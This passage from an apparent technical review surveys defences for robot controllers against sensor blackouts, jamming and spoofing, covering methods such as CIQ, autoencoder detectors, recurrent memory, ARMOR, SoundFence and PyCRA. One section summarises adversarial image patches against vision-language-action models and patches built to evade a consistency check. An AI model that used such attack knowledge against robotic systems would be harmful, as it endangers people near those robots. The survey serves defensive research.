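The score is of little use for judging black-outs, which usually exceed the limit. The researchers estimate $\beta$ by sampling the slope of the Q-values close to the true observation, and these samples don't constrain the Q-values at zero.

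CIQ's switch between Q-networks also restricts where the formula for $\beta$ applies. The formula requires a finite limit on how fast the Q-values change. If the predictor treats an observation as interrupted when $\hat{p}_t$ passes 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 brings in a different Q-network, and the Q-values can jump. The formula can therefore safely apply only where the predicted label stays the same, but a successful response to a black-out depends on the label changing.

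A controller that ignores its sensors also gets a perfect score. If it gives "straight" a Q-value of 5 and every other action 4, whatever the sensors report, then the slope is zero and $\beta$ is infinite. False observations can't change its action, but it also keeps going straight when there is a wall ahead. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside the return.

The action correction rate, another measure in the CIQ paper, is better suited to black-outs. It is the share of steps on which the controller chooses the same action from the interrupted observation as it would from the true one. It doesn't depend on the size of the error, so it works for zeros as well as for small noise. However, it gives every step equal weight, so a delivery robot could match its normal choice on 99% of steps and still fall down a staircase because of one wrong action.

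### When the interruptions aren't random

Yang and colleagues interrupted observations at random in the CIQ experiments. They did not test CIQ against an attacker who waits for the most damaging moment, like those in the simulations of timed attacks. This seems to me the most serious gap in the evidence for the method.

When every frame in the delivery robot's input is blank, the robot can't tell where it is. The interrupted Q-network can then only learn each action's average value across the situations where blank inputs occur in training. Suppose 99% of these inputs occur in an empty corridor, where "straight" is worth 5.0 and "stop" 4.9. The other 1% occur at the top of a staircase, where "straight" is worth 0 and "stop" 5. The averages are 4.95 for "straight" and 4.90 for "stop", so the robot learns to drive on when it can't see.

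This policy is the best one for these values when interruptions are random, but the worst when an attacker blanks the camera only at the staircase. "Stop" would become the better choice if the staircase accounted for more than about 2% of the blank inputs in training. Designers could exceed that share by interrupting the camera at dangerous moments more often than random timing would, but the robot would then make some unnecessary stops in the corridor.

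*Admissable* provides evidence of a similar problem with the choice of sensor. Its training method replaces a missing reading with zero and adds a list of 0s and 1s that tells the policy which reading is missing. Unlike CIQ, it also gives the policy these labels after training. One reading stays missing for a whole run, so the experiments test the effect of an attacker's choice of sensor but not of pulsed attacks.

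The paper compares two ways of choosing which reading to remove during training. One picks every reading equally often. The other regularly measures the return without each reading and picks readings roughly in inverse proportion to that return, so the robot practises more often without the readings whose loss does the most damage. If the robot gets a return of 100 without one reading and 1,000 without another, it practises without the first about ten times as often as without the second.

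The test robots were Hopper (11 readings), Walker (17) and Ant (105). Training on the damaging cases gave a better worst-case return on all three, and the advantage grew with the number of readings. On Ant, the policy trained on random choices still failed catastrophically when it lost its most important reading.

An average could hide such a failure. If losing one particular reading out of 105 reduced the return to zero and losing any other had no effect, the average return would fall by less than 1%. Random training would also remove that reading in only about 1% of its runs. The same reasoning applies to time steps, though nobody seems to have tested CIQ this way.

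Testing longer bursts would also be useful. *MEMBOT* (2025), which describes a controller with memory, says that few studies focus on sensor dropout and that most ignore outages correlated in time. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) is an exception. In its simulations, the controller loses 40% or 70% of its messages during bad periods, which last ten steps on average. A controller that filled the gaps using a learned model of its environment, without an interference label, beat PPO, a standard learning method, in all but four of the tasks.

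### Labels on larger robots

No independent team appears to have replicated the CIQ results. Some later projects use related ideas but differ too much to confirm or refute them. One of these, *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also combines a DQN with causal inference. Its DQN sees a partly masked video game screen and learns from a demonstrator that sees the whole screen. It outperformed the demonstrator in 7 of 12 games. Unlike CIQ, it doesn't switch between networks when an interruption begins.

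Like any DQN, CIQ needs a fixed list of actions. It can choose among four directions of travel, but a walking robot's joint torques vary continuously and don't fit in such a list. *Admissable* instead uses a learning method for continuous actions, and its labels also work with that method.

The vision-language-action models that control robot arms can also train with labelled interruptions. Jiang and colleagues trained two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on demonstrations in which some or all of the cameras were marked as missing. The model excludes a missing camera's input from its calculations instead of processing a black image. Some of the training gaps were lasting and others were intermittent, which makes this closer to preparation for pulsed attacks than most robot training.

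The full method, which also predicts some of the missing images, improved both models' success after a camera loss. For GR00T N1.5, it did better than a copy given the same amount of extra training on normal images, so the improvement wasn't due only to extra training. The robot also completed tasks outside the simulator with a camera cut off partway through. In the simulated benchmark, however, every lost camera stayed off until the end of the run, so the results don't show how well the model handles a camera that keeps cutting out and coming back.

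The benchmark also gives the model a label identifying the failed camera. This is realistic when a camera stops sending frames, because the robot's software can detect that none have arrived. It is less realistic for a dazzled camera, which keeps sending images on time. In CIQ, the controller has the harder task of inferring the label from the false observation itself.

If a driver program knows that a reading never arrived, it can send the controller a "missing" label instead of a zero, so the controller doesn't have to guess whether a zero is a real measurement. This takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't help when a sensor reports a false value as a normal measurement.

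Separate networks for separate conditions can also help with other faults. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains separate expert policies for different failed legs on a four-legged robot and compares them with a single policy in simulation and on hardware. A broken leg tends to stay broken, but a pulsed attack could force a switching controller to change networks several times a second. CIQ's tests with short bursts on CartPole are some of the only evidence about how well such rapid switching works.

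All of these methods require training or retraining the policy, which a hospital that buys a finished robot usually can't do. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, left the policy unchanged and added an external monitor that diagnoses and repairs faulty sensor inputs. On a simulated four-legged robot with sensor faults, successful walks rose from 259 to 382 out of 640 with the monitor active during the run. It raised no false alarms in 64 runs without faults. The robot still failed in 40% of the faulty runs. The researchers also chose some of the faults after screening them, so the success rate on other faults could be quite different.

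## Detecting, reconstructing and remembering lost observations

A robot in use isn't told which readings have been interfered with, so it has to recognise false readings or act sensibly without recognising them. Some researchers reconstruct the lost reading, while others give the policy a memory. A recent method checks a robot arm's camera against the sensors in its joints.

### Flagging and replacing a false reading

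Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, leave the trained policy unchanged and put two neural networks in front of it. The first, the detector, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. It trains only on undisturbed runs, so it should copy normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. If $o_{t,j}$ is reading number $j$ in the observation and $o'_{t,j}$ is the detector's copy, the detector raises an alarm when

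$$\max_j |o_{t,j} - o'_{t,j}| > C,$$

where $C$ is a threshold. A single bad reading is enough. Suppose the delivery robot receives a distance of 0 metres and a speed of 0.5 metres a second, and the detector's copy is 1.2 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, the error of 1.2 in the distance raises the alarm.

After an alarm, a second autoencoder, the denoiser, replaces the whole observation; otherwise, the policy receives the original. The denoiser learns from pairs of true and attacked observations. Xiong and colleagues create the attacked ones by altering recorded data, so training doesn't require a robot to fall. Both networks also keep a running summary of earlier observations, which the denoiser can use to produce the replacement.

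They tested this on five simulated robots, with two policies each, against four attacks. The attacks changed each reading by at most 0.075 to 0.15, depending on the robot, and occurred only when the policy's estimate of its future reward was low, for example when a running robot was about to fall. The table shows the average reward under one of these attacks, which searches for the small change that most alters the robot's action. The policies learned with TD3, a standard method for continuous actions.

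| Robot | No attack, with defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,506 | 390 | 2,219 |
| Walker2d | 4,712 | 751 | 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,935 | 1,770 | 8,946 |
| Ant | 5,804 | 603 | 3,516 |
| Humanoid | 5,438 | 431 | 4,849 |

The defence raised the reward in all 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack, but sometimes left it far below normal. In one test on Ant, a four-legged robot, the reward rose from −157 to 1,042, compared with 5,538 without an attack. An attacker who knew about the defence and targeted it directly could reduce the defended reward by at most a further 28%. In many cases the reward rose instead, probably because it is hard to fool both the detector and the policy with the same small change.

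False alarms did little harm. The least accurate detector correctly classified about 95% of undisturbed observations, which for a robot with ten observations a second means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Even so, the defended policies kept at least 91% of their normal reward.

None of the four attacks was a zero-out. An observation of all zeros should usually be easy to flag. For a standing Hopper, a height of zero is far outside anything the detector has learned to copy. (CartPole, where all zeros are a normal observation, is an exception.)

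Replacing a zeroed observation is harder than detecting it. The denoiser has learned to undo changes of up to 0.15, but a zeroed height is wrong by more than 1, so the denoiser could supply a bad guess even when the detector correctly raises an alarm. Engineers could easily add zeroed observations to its training data by overwriting recorded numbers. A long blackout would still be difficult to handle, because both networks update their running summaries with whatever arrives, and after many zeros those summaries may contain little about the robot's true situation.

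A plausible zero in one reading is also harder to detect than a blank observation. If the delivery robot's distance readings run 1.50, 1.45, 1.40 and then 0, the sudden drop makes the false zero easy to spot. But a speed of zero could mean that the robot has stopped, which happens many times in normal data. The detector doesn't have the true value, so it compares the reading with its own reconstruction of that reading. If it reconstructs the false zero accurately, it raises no alarm. To catch the false zero, it would have to learn that a robot can't have stopped if its distance to the wall is still shrinking.

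Newer methods use diffusion models for reconstruction, which learn to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) trains one on undisturbed runs, then uses it to turn a suspicious observation into a set of plausible true states. A set represents uncertainty better than a single replacement does, and a cautious policy could choose an action that is acceptable for every state in it. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) uses diffusion to handle false and incomplete observations together, by treating the falsification as part of the noise to remove.

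These methods rely on what a slightly altered image still shows of the scene, and a black image shows nothing. A diffusion model that starts from a black image might produce a realistic corridor that isn't the one the robot is in, so any useful information has to come from before the blackout.

### Carrying information through a gap

A recurrent policy stores that information in a memory, $h_t$, which it updates at every step:

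$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t).$$

If the observation $o_t$ is blank, the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ can still contain the robot's last known position and speed, and the network can learn to update its estimate without a new reading. This resembles the prediction step of a Kalman filter, except that the network has to learn the robot's motion from examples. It also has to learn which observations to ignore.

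Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, gave a DQN this kind of memory by replacing one of its layers with an LSTM, a network that can learn what to store and what to forget. They tested it on Atari games whose screens went blank at random half of the time. The network received one frame at a time, with no label marking the blank ones.

In Pong, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, the recurrent network averaged 12.1 and a DQN with stacked frames averaged −9.9. But Pong was the only one of ten flickering games in which the recurrent network had a statistically significant advantage. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, it did significantly worse than the DQN (618 against 1,686). Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence had no systematic benefit over stacking frames.

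The random flicker may explain part of this, because it blanks all ten frames in a stack only 0.1% of the time. An attacker who blanks ten frames in a row removes that advantage.

Memory also helped networks trained without blank screens. Both the recurrent and non-recurrent networks got much worse when the screens began to flicker, but the recurrent one kept a larger share of its score at every rate of flicker. This matters for a robot whose designers didn't expect an attack.

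Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, tested long gaps in a simulation where a robot arm defends a goal in air hockey. The arm receives the puck's position for 100 milliseconds, then the position reads zero for up to 400 milliseconds, or 20 control steps. Many shots come in pairs in which the two pucks are at almost the same point when the blackout begins but are heading for opposite sides of the goal. A policy without memory receives the same observation for both at that moment, so it can't determine which way to move.

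With no blackout, a policy with memory saved 99.6% of shots and one without saved 90.7%. With a 400-millisecond blackout, they saved 96.9% and 33.3%. Erasing the first policy's memory when the blackout began cut its saves from 96.0% to 50.2%. Since nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that the policy was using what it remembered.

They also trained smaller policies to copy the successful one. During a 400-millisecond blackout, a policy with a simple memory saved 98.3% of shots, and one with a stack of the last ten puck readings saved 86.0%. The stack covers about 200 milliseconds, so it contained only zeros for the second half of the blackout. It still did surprisingly well, perhaps because the arm had already started moving the right way and its joint readings then served as a kind of memory. On the unpaired shots, which were harder, the stack saved only 51.6%, against 91.6% for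 the simple memory.

In that simple memory, each of 64 numbers keeps a fixed fraction of its value at every step and adds something from the new observation. A number that keeps 99% per step still has 82% of its original value after 20 steps, while one that keeps 61% has lost almost all of it. Training can adjust these fractions, so the policy can hold some information for a long time and replace the rest quickly.

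The task is easier than handling a real attack in two ways. The observation includes a flag for whether the puck is visible, so the policy never has to distinguish a real zero from a false one. A hidden puck also slides at nearly constant speed, apart from bounces, whereas a person in a hospital corridor can turn around. Each run had only one blackout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the memory would still work under a series of pulses with little time between them to observe the puck.

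Without a reliable flag for lost readings, memory can also prolong the error from a false zero, as a Kalman filter can. A detector like the one by Xiong and colleagues could supply the flag, but the detector's mistakes would then affect the policy.

*MEMBOT* reports less encouraging results. At random steps, it replaces the whole observation, including the simulated arm's readings of its own position, with zeros. The table shows how often policies with and without memory completed three tasks.

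| Task | Memory, all readings | Memory, half the readings | No memory, all readings | No memory, half the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | 95% | 9% | 46% | 1% |
| Press a handle | 82% | 7% | 39% | 1% |
| Close a drawer | 54% | 62% | 64% | 37% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method keeps up to 80% of its peak performance when half the observations are missing. That matches the result on the drawer task, but success on the plate and handle tasks fell below 10%. With half the readings, memory was better than no memory in every case. On the plate and handle tasks, however, it was already about twice as good with all the readings, so part of its advantage there must be unrelated to missing readings.

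The air-hockey arm lost only its readings of the puck and still received its own joint positions. That probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, and it's a reason to keep a robot's sensors on separate data links where possible.

A robot can also remember a plan. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) plans a whole task in advance, refines the plan as observations arrive, and follows the existing plan when they don't. The policies it was compared with hold their position until the next observation. This approach resembles the buffer of predicted commands that Feng and Tesi used, and it has the same weakness, since the robot can't react to changes during the gap.

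### Robots that learned to drive blind

Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, put a simulated wheeled robot in a maze 10 metres square. In some tests, the maze contained a zone where every pixel of the camera image turned black. They compared four learning methods. TD3 and PPO have no memory, PPO-LSTM is PPO with a memory, and DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings that includes one. (The successful air-hockey policy was also a DreamerV3 policy.)

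The table shows how often each method reached its goal. The zones in these tests were 3 metres square.

| Method | Trained and tested without zones | Trained with zones, tested without | Trained and tested with zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 90.8% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
| TD3 | 88.8% | 82.4% | 73.2% |
| PPO-LSTM | 82.2% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| PPO | 71.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |

Training with zones raised DreamerV3's success in the zones from 73.2% to 80.6% and TD3's from 68.4% to 73.2%, but made performance worse when the camera worked. PPO-LSTM was the only method that didn't improve in the zones, and after this training it did worse there than plain PPO. Wisniewski and colleagues found this surprising, because a robot that can't see should benefit from remembering. But adding a memory doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn to use it. The failure may be a training problem, since they also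 couldn't get PPO-LSTM to learn the task with LiDAR at all.

To see what the robots did while blind, the researchers removed the obstacles and centred the black zone on the goal. A PPO robot trained without zones stopped when its camera went black, and it reached the goal in 5 runs out of 100. One trained with zones reached it in 75, but it did so by driving in circles in the dark until it ran into the goal, not by remembering where the goal was.

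A similar pattern appeared in tests with strong random noise added to the LiDAR in a zone 7 metres square, this time with obstacles. The robot trained without noise reached its goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time in the other 50 runs. The robot trained with noise reached the goal 49 times, nearly twice as often, but it also crashed 51 times, more than twice as often.

The rewards encouraged driving blind. The robot received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for crashing and −0.02 for every other step, up to 50 steps. Standing still for the whole run therefore scored −1. Driving blind for 25 steps scored 0.5 if the robot reached the goal and −1.5 if it crashed, so it was better than standing still if the robot reached the goal more than a quarter of the time. If a crash had scored −10, the robot would have had to reach the goal about 86% of the time.

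The black zones also favour reckless driving more than a pulsed attack would, because a robot that stops inside a zone stays blind until the run ends, whereas one that stops during a half-second pulse soon sees again. Stopping has its own drawbacks, but a benchmark with pulses might well produce more cautious policies, especially if it penalised crashes more heavily.

### Learning from a teacher that knows about the attack

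*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trains a drone's controller in two stages. In the first, a "teacher" network receives the drone's sensor readings and information available only in simulation: which sensor is under attack, how large the error is and how long it has lasted. The teacher compresses these inputs into a short list of numbers that describes the drone's condition, and the control policy learns to fly from that list.

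A real drone doesn't have the simulator's information, so in the second stage a "student" network learns to produce the same list from the recent history of sensor readings alone. If $l_t$ is the student's list and $\bar{l}_t$ is the teacher's, training reduces

$$\|l_t - \bar{l}_t\|^2 + \|a(l_t) - a(\bar{l}_t)\|^2 + L_{\text{attack}}.$$

The first term makes the lists similar, and the second makes the policy choose similar actions from them. The third penalises the student for misidentifying the type of attack. The finished drone uses the student and the policy without any labels. Like CIQ, the method uses knowledge of the attack only during training, but its policy doesn't switch between two networks.

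The table compares it in simulation with RARL, which trains a policy against an opponent that learns to disturb it. Neither crashed in these tests.

| Sensor attacked | Type of error | ARMOR success | RARL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Slow drift | 87% | 82% |
| Gyroscope | Oscillation | 83% | 78% |
| Accelerometer | Oscillation | 83% | 80% |
| Magnetometer | Random | 94% | 92% |
| Optical flow (a camera that measures motion) | Random | 90% | 83% |

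A flight counted as successful if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal, which would be far too loose for an indoor robot. ARMOR's average advantage over RARL was only about four percentage points, but the difference was larger for attacks missing from training. After training on GPS errors alone, ARMOR completed 60% of flights under a gyroscope attack without crashing, while RARL completed none and crashed in 60%. After training on gyroscope errors alone, ARMOR completed 70% of flights under a GPS attack and RARL completed 5%. Dash and colleagues list the paper for ICRA 2026, a major robotics conference.

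This is encouraging for designers who can't list every possible attack, but every attack in the tests added an error to a reading that was still arriving. A GPS reading that is wrong by a steady 5 metres still changes by 1 metre when the drone moves 1 metre, so the student can learn to recover the motion from it. If the GPS reading is stuck at zero, it contains no information about the motion, and the student would have to rely on the other sensors and on readings from before the interruption. It might learn to do that if it were trained on zero-outs, but Dash and colleagues didn't test any.

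### Comparing the camera with the joints

A robot arm's joint sensors can help check its camera because the arm is usually in view. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use the joint sensors, the known shape of the arm's parts and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. They then find where the vision-language-action model locates the arm by comparing its internal representation of each image patch with typical representations of the arm and the background, recorded in advance from normal images.

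The check gives every patch $k$ a weight $\pi_k$ for how much it resembles the arm, with the weights adding up to 1. If $d_k$ is the distance from that patch to the nearest place where the arm should be, the disagreement is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}.$$

If all the weight lies where the joints predict, $D$ is zero. If 10% of it lies ten patches away, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 100}$, or about 3.2. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the parts of the image that contribute most to it and, without retraining the model, makes it ignore them a few at a time until $D$ is small enough.

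The attacks in this study were mostly patches, patterns designed to confuse the model when they appear in the camera's view. On a real arm told to put a toy duck in a bowl, the model succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With both the patch and the defence, it succeeded in 16 of 20, and the check detected the patch every time. In simulation, seven kinds of patch cut the OpenVLA model's success rate to 10% or less. The defence raised it to between 42% and 75%, depending on the patch and the tasks, compared with 53% to 78% without an attack.

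An attacker who knew about the check could design patches to pass it, but in tests these patches did about as little harm as random noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on how the model sees an object, rather than how it sees the arm, could get past the check.

Another test shows why a second sensor is valuable. The researchers added a picture of a second robot arm to the scene, which looks natural but misleads the model. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 50%. Of five detectors that used only the image, four scored between 50% and 53% on OpenVLA and the best scored 78%. The joint check scored 97%. A plausible zero poses the same problem for the detector by Xiong and colleagues, because the reading itself looks normal.

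Nobody has reported testing the joint check on zero-outs, so we can only infer whether it would detect them. A black image contains nothing that resembles an arm, but the weights still have to add up to 1, so they would probably spread across the image and produce a large disagreement. However, a line of code can also detect a black image, and the second half of the defence wouldn't help because the image has no good part left to use.

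The check could be more useful against frozen images, which look normal and did more damage than black ones in most of Suh and colleagues' tests. As the real arm moved, its position would differ more and more from the one shown in the frozen image. This should work for a fixed camera that views the whole scene, but probably not for a wrist camera, which moves with the gripper and always sees it in nearly the same place.

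The method also assumes that the joint sensors are correct. If an attacker zeroed those instead, the calculation would place the arm in the wrong part of the image, and the disagreement would be just as large. The defence would then treat the camera image as faulty and hide correct parts of it, possibly including the arm itself. A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, but working out which one to trust requires a third source of information, such as the commands recently sent to the motors.

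## Defences built into sensors and vehicles

Learned detectors and the joint check examine a reading after the sensor has sent it. Other defences work inside the sensor, or replace a suspect reading before the controller acts on it. Some of these restore the measurement, so the robot keeps working almost normally, while others only signal to the controller that the measurement is lost.

A warning still helps a lot, because a Kalman filter can then skip the false reading and rely on its prediction for a while. According to Erba and colleagues, ArduPilot's failsafe also responds to a warning by landing the drone when the readings disagree too much with the state estimate for more than a second. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) point out in *SpecGuard* that landing isn't always safe, because the drone may come down somewhere dangerous or where the attacker can take it.

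A defence can't restore a reading once the sensor has saturated. Suppose a sensor can report at most 255 and a second device measures the false signal. If the false signal is 100 and the output is 140, the true signal must be 40. If the false signal is 300, the output is 255 whatever the true signal was, and subtracting gives a meaningless −45. Barua and Al Faruque list 15 published defences and note that seven of them don't work on a saturated sensor.

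### Shields, filters and saturation alarms

A shield keeps the false signal out, so the controller receives a true reading. Barua and Al Faruque consider shielding a cheap and quick measure against sound, ultrasound and infrared light, but a strong enough magnetic field can penetrate even a thick shield. In the SpecGuard paper, Dash and colleagues add that shields trap heat, which affects a vehicle's circuits. A shield also can't cover the opening through which a sensor takes its measurement. For example, a lightproof box would protect a camera from lasers but would also block the light it needs to form an image.

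Filters remove signals outside the frequency range that a sensor is meant to measure, such as ultrasound in a microphone built for speech. They can't remove a false signal in the same range as the true one, so they do little to stop visible light from dazzling a camera or ultrasound from jamming an ultrasonic sensor.

For accelerometers, Trippel and colleagues proposed cancelling the false signal by choosing when to sample it. Sound makes the sensor's moving part swing back and forth, so if the error is $+e$ at one moment, it is $-e$ half a swing later. If the true value is $x$, averaging two readings taken half a swing apart gives

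$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x+e)+(x-e)\big] = x.$$

Averaging the readings restores the true value unless the false signal shifts every reading by the same amount. For pressure sensors, Tu and colleagues used a second device to measure the false signal and subtract it. Barua and Al Faruque list the distance between the two devices as a weakness, presumably because the devices don't pick up exactly the same signal.

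Once a sensor saturates, it can at best raise an alarm. The simplest alarm checks whether the output is stuck at its limit. This works well for a camera, whose image rarely turns completely white, but poorly for an ultrasonic sensor, which also normally reads its maximum distance in an empty corridor.

An alarm based on the raw signal should work better. Some of the ultrasonic sensors that Yan and colleagues jammed reported a clear path because their circuits had raised the detection threshold above the noise. A sensor could send that threshold to the controller along with the distance, and an unusually high threshold would be a warning. For ultrasonic sensors, this is only a proposal, but Park and colleagues similarly measured the light level at a medical infusion pump's optical sensor to detect attacks.

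### Random timing in ultrasonic sensors

In *SoundFence*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2021) tested a defence for ordinary ultrasonic sensors. These sensors usually send pulses on a fixed schedule, so an attacker who knows the schedule can time false echoes to create a phantom obstacle at a steady distance. SoundFence randomises the gaps between pulses.

If the sensor delays its pulse by $\Delta$, the real echo also arrives later by $\Delta$, so the measured distance to the real object doesn't change. The false echo still arrives when the attacker planned, so the false distance shrinks by $\tfrac{1}{2}c\Delta$, where $c$ is the speed of sound. A delay of 10 milliseconds shortens it by about 1.7 metres. SoundFence varies the gap between pulses by up to 200 milliseconds, so many false echoes arrive when the sensor isn't listening for one.

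A continuous jammer does not depend on timing, because its noise fills the listening period whenever that period begins. The sensor keeps reporting zero or maximum distance.

Lou and colleagues placed a sensor and an attacking device on a table and muffled the real echo, which made the attack easier. With random timing, false echoes registered in 29% and 52% of measurements at two slow sending rates, and in every measurement at two faster rates. The false distances still varied at the faster rates, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 metres at one and half a metre at the other.

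SoundFence detects the attack by counting how many recent readings differ sharply from the one before. Lou and colleagues found no single rule that worked for all attacks, so they chose one for each of three rates and proposed running them side by side.

| Rate of false echoes | Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | More than 15 jumps of over 10 cm in 20 readings | 96.7% | 0.12% of readings |
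| Medium | More than 8 jumps of over 80 cm in 13 readings | 97.3% | 0% |
| Slow | More than 2 jumps of over 2.5 m in 7 readings | 95.3% | 3.3% of readings |

They picked the best rules after collecting the data, so the results on new data would probably be a little worse.

Random timing also makes readings less frequent. A car's ultrasonic sensor normally takes about ten readings a second, but with SoundFence it takes about five on average and at least three. The delivery robot, moving at 0.5 metres a second, would travel up to 15 centimetres between readings instead of 5.

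At five readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 3.3% means a false alarm about every six seconds on average, although the alarms may come in clusters. A robot that stopped for ten seconds at each one would hardly move.

The rules are also slow compared with a short pulse. The rule that requires more than 15 jumps needs at least 16 readings, which take about three seconds. Each attack in the test lasted about five seconds, but a half-second burst would end long before that rule could be triggered. The rule for slow echoes needs only three jumps, which take about 0.6 seconds. Steady jamming may cause only two jumps, one when it starts and one when it stops, which isn't enough to trigger any of the three rules.

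Lou and colleagues rank attackers by what they know. A Level 0 attacker knows nothing about the sensor, and a Level 1 attacker has learned its usual timing in advance. A Level 2 attacker has also observed the particular vehicle to some extent, and a Level 3 attacker listens to the sensor's pulses and responds in real time. The tests of random timing covered only Levels 0 and 1. Random timing does little against a Level 3 attacker, who can hear when each pulse goes out.

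SoundFence has a separate check for these attackers. A real echo from an obstacle comes with weaker side echoes from nearby surfaces. A false echo travels straight from the attacker's device to the sensor, so it is much stronger than its side echoes. SoundFence calculates the ratio

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{power of the side echoes}}{\text{power of the main echo}}$$

and rejects the echo if $\lambda$ is too low. If the side echoes have a power of 20, for example, a real main echo of 100 gives a ratio of 0.2 and a false one of 400 gives 0.05. A threshold of 0.15 would separate them.

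With the best settings, the check correctly sorted all 50 real echoes and all 50 false ones. With other settings, it missed 20% of the false echoes or rejected 14% of the real ones. Lou and colleagues chose the settings using the same 100 recordings, and a check that catches all 50 false echoes could still have a true miss rate of up to about 6%. Lou and colleagues also recorded the echoes with a separate laboratory microphone because their sensor didn't output its raw signal, and many finished robots would have the same problem.

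SoundFence's developers acknowledge that very rapid false pulses might defeat both checks, and they didn't test the defence on a vehicle. SoundFence also can't always recover the true distance. The sensor can still pick up the real echo when random timing makes a false one miss the listening period, but if a false echo gets through, SoundFence can only reject it.

### Sensors that fall silent and listen

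A sensor can easily detect steady jamming if it sometimes stops emitting and listens, which is the idea behind PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication). Shoukry, Martin and colleagues first published the method in 2015 and gave the full version in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016).

An active sensor, such as a radar or an ultrasonic sensor, emits a signal and measures what comes back. Let $A(t)$ be the signal it would normally emit. With PyCRA it emits

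$$B(t) = u(t)\,A(t), \qquad u(t) \in \{0,1\},$$

where $u$ drops to 0 for a few milliseconds at random moments. Walls and wheels emit nothing of their own, so the sensor should then measure nothing. Any remaining signal must come from somewhere else.

An attacker can try to go silent at the same moment, but no physical device stops instantly. The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. In one example, it took 35 milliseconds and the attacker's took only 2, so the sensor's own signal could have hidden the attacker's. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how its signal should fade, subtracts the prediction from the measurement, and averages the squares of the differences $z$:

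$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau} z(\tau)^2$$

If $g$ exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on a magnetic wheel-speed sensor, the type used in anti-lock brakes. On a bench, a motor turned a toothed ring from a car in front of the sensor. In more than 30 experiments, PyCRA could reliably detect an attacker whose device took 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds to switch off. When the sensor took samples three times as often, PyCRA could detect a device that took only 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds. Shoukry and colleagues say that commercial components capable of such an attack are much slower than that.

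PyCRA can also restore some readings. Suppose the signal from a wheel contains two regular patterns, one matching five turns a second and the other twelve. During a silence, the true pattern fades as the model predicts, while the false one lasts slightly too long. The sensor can then discard the false pattern and report the true speed. In more than 90 experiments, 10 to 15 milliseconds were usually enough to identify the false pattern. This method requires the false signal to have a regular pattern. Jamming noise may have none, so PyCRA can detect it but may be unable to recover the true reading.

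A short pulse can also fall between two silences. If the silences come at random at an average of $k$ a second, the chance that a burst of $L$ seconds avoids all of them is

$$e^{-kL}.$$

With two silences a second, a half-second burst goes undetected 37% of the time. Five such bursts would all go undetected only 0.7% of the time, so PyCRA should be good at detecting repeated pulsed attacks but may miss the first pulse.

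Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) argue in *Sampling Race* that an attacker who reacts fast enough can avoid detection. They built PyCRA's check into a medical drop counter and bypassed it with cheap equipment. They also give a theoretical argument and conclude that there is no robust, general defence against spoofing of active sensors.

Shoukry and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply. In their 2016 paper, published three months before the objection, they had already conceded that better attack equipment will lower PyCRA's detection rate. They also described an addition called the confusion phase, in which the sensor starts emitting again very weakly after a silence, so that background noise makes it hard for the attacker to tell when to resume. Resuming too early reveals the attack, while waiting leaves the sensor with some true readings.

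If the attacker resumes too early with probability $\alpha$ each time, the chance of catching them within $K$ silences is at least

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^K.$$

For $\alpha = 1\%$ and 100 silences, that is 63%. The confusion phase mainly makes it harder to resume an attack at the right time, so it may not stop an attacker who can go silent fast enough. PyCRA is still useful against crude jammers, which keep transmitting through the silences.

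Researchers disagree about whether PyCRA would work on ultrasonic sensors. Lou and colleagues say it can't, because the sensor keeps ringing after it stops emitting. Shoukry and colleagues list ultrasound among the likely applications, and they designed their model to subtract this kind of fading signal. PyCRA can't protect cameras, gyroscopes or accelerometers, because they don't emit a signal that they could switch off.

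### Sensors of different types

A second sensor of the same type gives little protection, because the same false signal can reach both. Sensors of different types are harder to attack at the same time.

Suppose the delivery robot has three range sensors of different types, which report 1.50, 1.52 and 0 metres. The middle value, 1.50, is a good estimate even if the robot can't identify the faulty sensor. If an attacker zeroes two of them, the middle value is 0. For the middle value to remain reliable when $k$ sensors give false readings, the robot needs at least $2k+1$ sensors.

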